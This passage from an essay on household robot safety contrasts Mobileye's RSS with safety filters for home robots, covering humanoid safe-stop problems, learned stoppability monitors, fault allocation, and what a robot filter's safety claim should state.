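Mobileye can test new perception software on recordings from billions of miles of driving. Mobileye's *Pioneering physical AI* reports that the company has shipped 250 million systems. Household datasets are much smaller. HomeSafeBench places its hazards in 12 rooms from three simulated homes, and *EmbodiSafety* covers 844 visual scenarios.

The recordings are also harder to collect. Sinha and colleagues note that robotics teams mostly gather and release examples of experts succeeding at tasks, and that recording dangerous failures could endanger people and robots. A fleet of home robots would eventually produce a large archive, but owners may refuse to share it. As a warning, Sinha and colleagues cite a Roomba that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020.

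Even a large archive of robot recordings would be less useful than Mobileye's, because a robot rearranges its surroundings as it works. Engineers can replay a recorded image to test whether new software recognises a laptop. But if the new software would have put the laptop somewhere else, the rest of the recording shows a scene that would not have occurred.

### When stopping isn't safe

RSS can rely on braking because a car that has stopped usually stays upright. Most factory machines also stay upright when stopped, so an emergency stop simply cuts their power. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap. The safety system they built commands a Unitree G1 humanoid to stop and stand still if someone enters its work area.

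Engineers can use established standards to calculate the reliability of everything up to the stop command. In a Siemens reference design, the parts that detect an emergency stop and issue the command fail dangerously about 6 times per billion hours. Ding and colleagues have no such figure for how the humanoid responds, because its response depends on the robot's own balancing software, which nobody has certified. As with RSS, a calculation can be correct for one part of the system but omit the part most likely to fail.

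*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a safe-stoppable envelope, the set of states from which a fallback controller can reliably bring the robot to a stable position. The robot must stay inside this envelope at all times. The envelope closely resembles the safe distance in RSS, which also keeps a machine in states where its emergency response will work. But engineers calculate the safe distance from a formula, while a neural network learns the envelope.

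The learned versions usually work. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) reports a 96.4% success rate over 179,650 simulated starts from unfamiliar movements, which means almost 6,500 failures. In some states, such as a fast run or a moment with both feet off the ground, forcing the robot to stop upright can be worse than a controlled fall.

A robot may be dangerous even when it stands still, for example if it is holding a pan of hot oil or has turned on the stove. Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot's obligations continue after it abandons a task, so a robot that receives a new request while carrying a drink should put the drink down first.

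This undermines the RSS method of handling one road user at a time, which depends on responses that never conflict. In a kitchen, one rule may require the robot to stop because a child is near, while another requires it to keep moving so it can put down a hot pan. The robot then has to consider both rules together, and separate proofs for each rule no longer guarantee that a safe action exists.

### Fault without a traffic code

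RSS builds on duties that drivers already have. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) quotes the 2017 paper's discussion of duty-of-care law and derives a sixth rule from it, that a car shouldn't wait forever for a perfect gap when changing lanes. No comparable code determines whether a robot carrying soup or a child running down the hall has right of way. Tsai and colleagues do point to a standard that applies in homes, though, ISO 13482, which covers hazards from personal-care robots to people and, where relevant, to pets and property.

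For collisions, roboticists have a substitute for fault that doesn't depend on law. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves passive safety, which means that the robot is standing still in any collision with a moving obstacle. A stronger version also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. The proofs allow for bounded sensor errors and predate RSS by a year. But passive safety doesn't cover semantic hazards, since a robot standing still with a boiling pan at a toddler's height meets the definition.

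*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) also considers how people and machines should share responsibility. It objects that RSS relies on writing down acceptable actions by hand, which is hard for robots in open-world settings. It instead assumes that a person will consider at least one evasive action from a given set, such as braking while steering in some direction. This assumption is reasonable for a driver but not for a toddler or a dog.

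In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023), Cosner, Chen and colleagues learn each party's share of responsibility from driving data and build it into a control barrier function. A similar method for homes would need recordings of people and robots making way for each other. It would also learn what people usually do, which may differ from what they ought to do.

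Many semantic constraints for a household robot could work without a definition of fault. If the robot spills water on a laptop, the owner will care much more about the damage than about who should have moved the laptop. The robot's maker could count the spills regardless of fault.

### The case for a filter anyway

A filter with uncertain constraints is still much better than none. Learned robot policies sometimes do dangerous things even when the danger is obvious, and Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot's actions can contradict its own sensible plan. A filter can block these actions whatever their cause. Brunke and colleagues also tried their filter on learned policies for five carrying tasks in a real kitchen, where it stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove.

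The filter also helps engineers find the remaining risk. If the barrier function works and the robot still breaks a rule, the likely causes are a wrong constraint, a wrong model of the robot's movements or the lack of any permitted action. Ravichandran and colleagues could trace each failure to its source because the constraints were a separate part of the system. They would have learned much less from an end-to-end policy with the same accident rate.

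Tsai and colleagues agree that such filters are useful but point out that passing a check shows only that an action satisfied one representation of the rule, given the evidence available at the time. Both positions are right, and they are compatible as long as nobody presents the theorem as the robot's accident rate. For the robot with two checks and 5% shared misses, an accurate headline figure would be about one violation a year, even though the filter enforces every constraint it receives.

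A robot filter's safety claim should state:

- which harms it covers, in words that an owner would recognise, and who chose the rules and margins
- what the proof assumes about the robot's movements, its starting position and the people around it, and what the software does if no command satisfies every constraint
- how often the constraints are wrong, with separate rates for misses and ghosts, and how the testers settled disagreements about what counts as a hazard
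- which homes, tasks and objects the tests covered, and how many hazards a day the robot is likely to meet, so that readers can convert the miss rate into violations per year
- how often redundant checks miss the same hazard, or what overlap the calculation assumes if nobody has measured it
- what the robot does when it stops or gives up, how often this works, and whether it still works in mid-step or with a load in its hands
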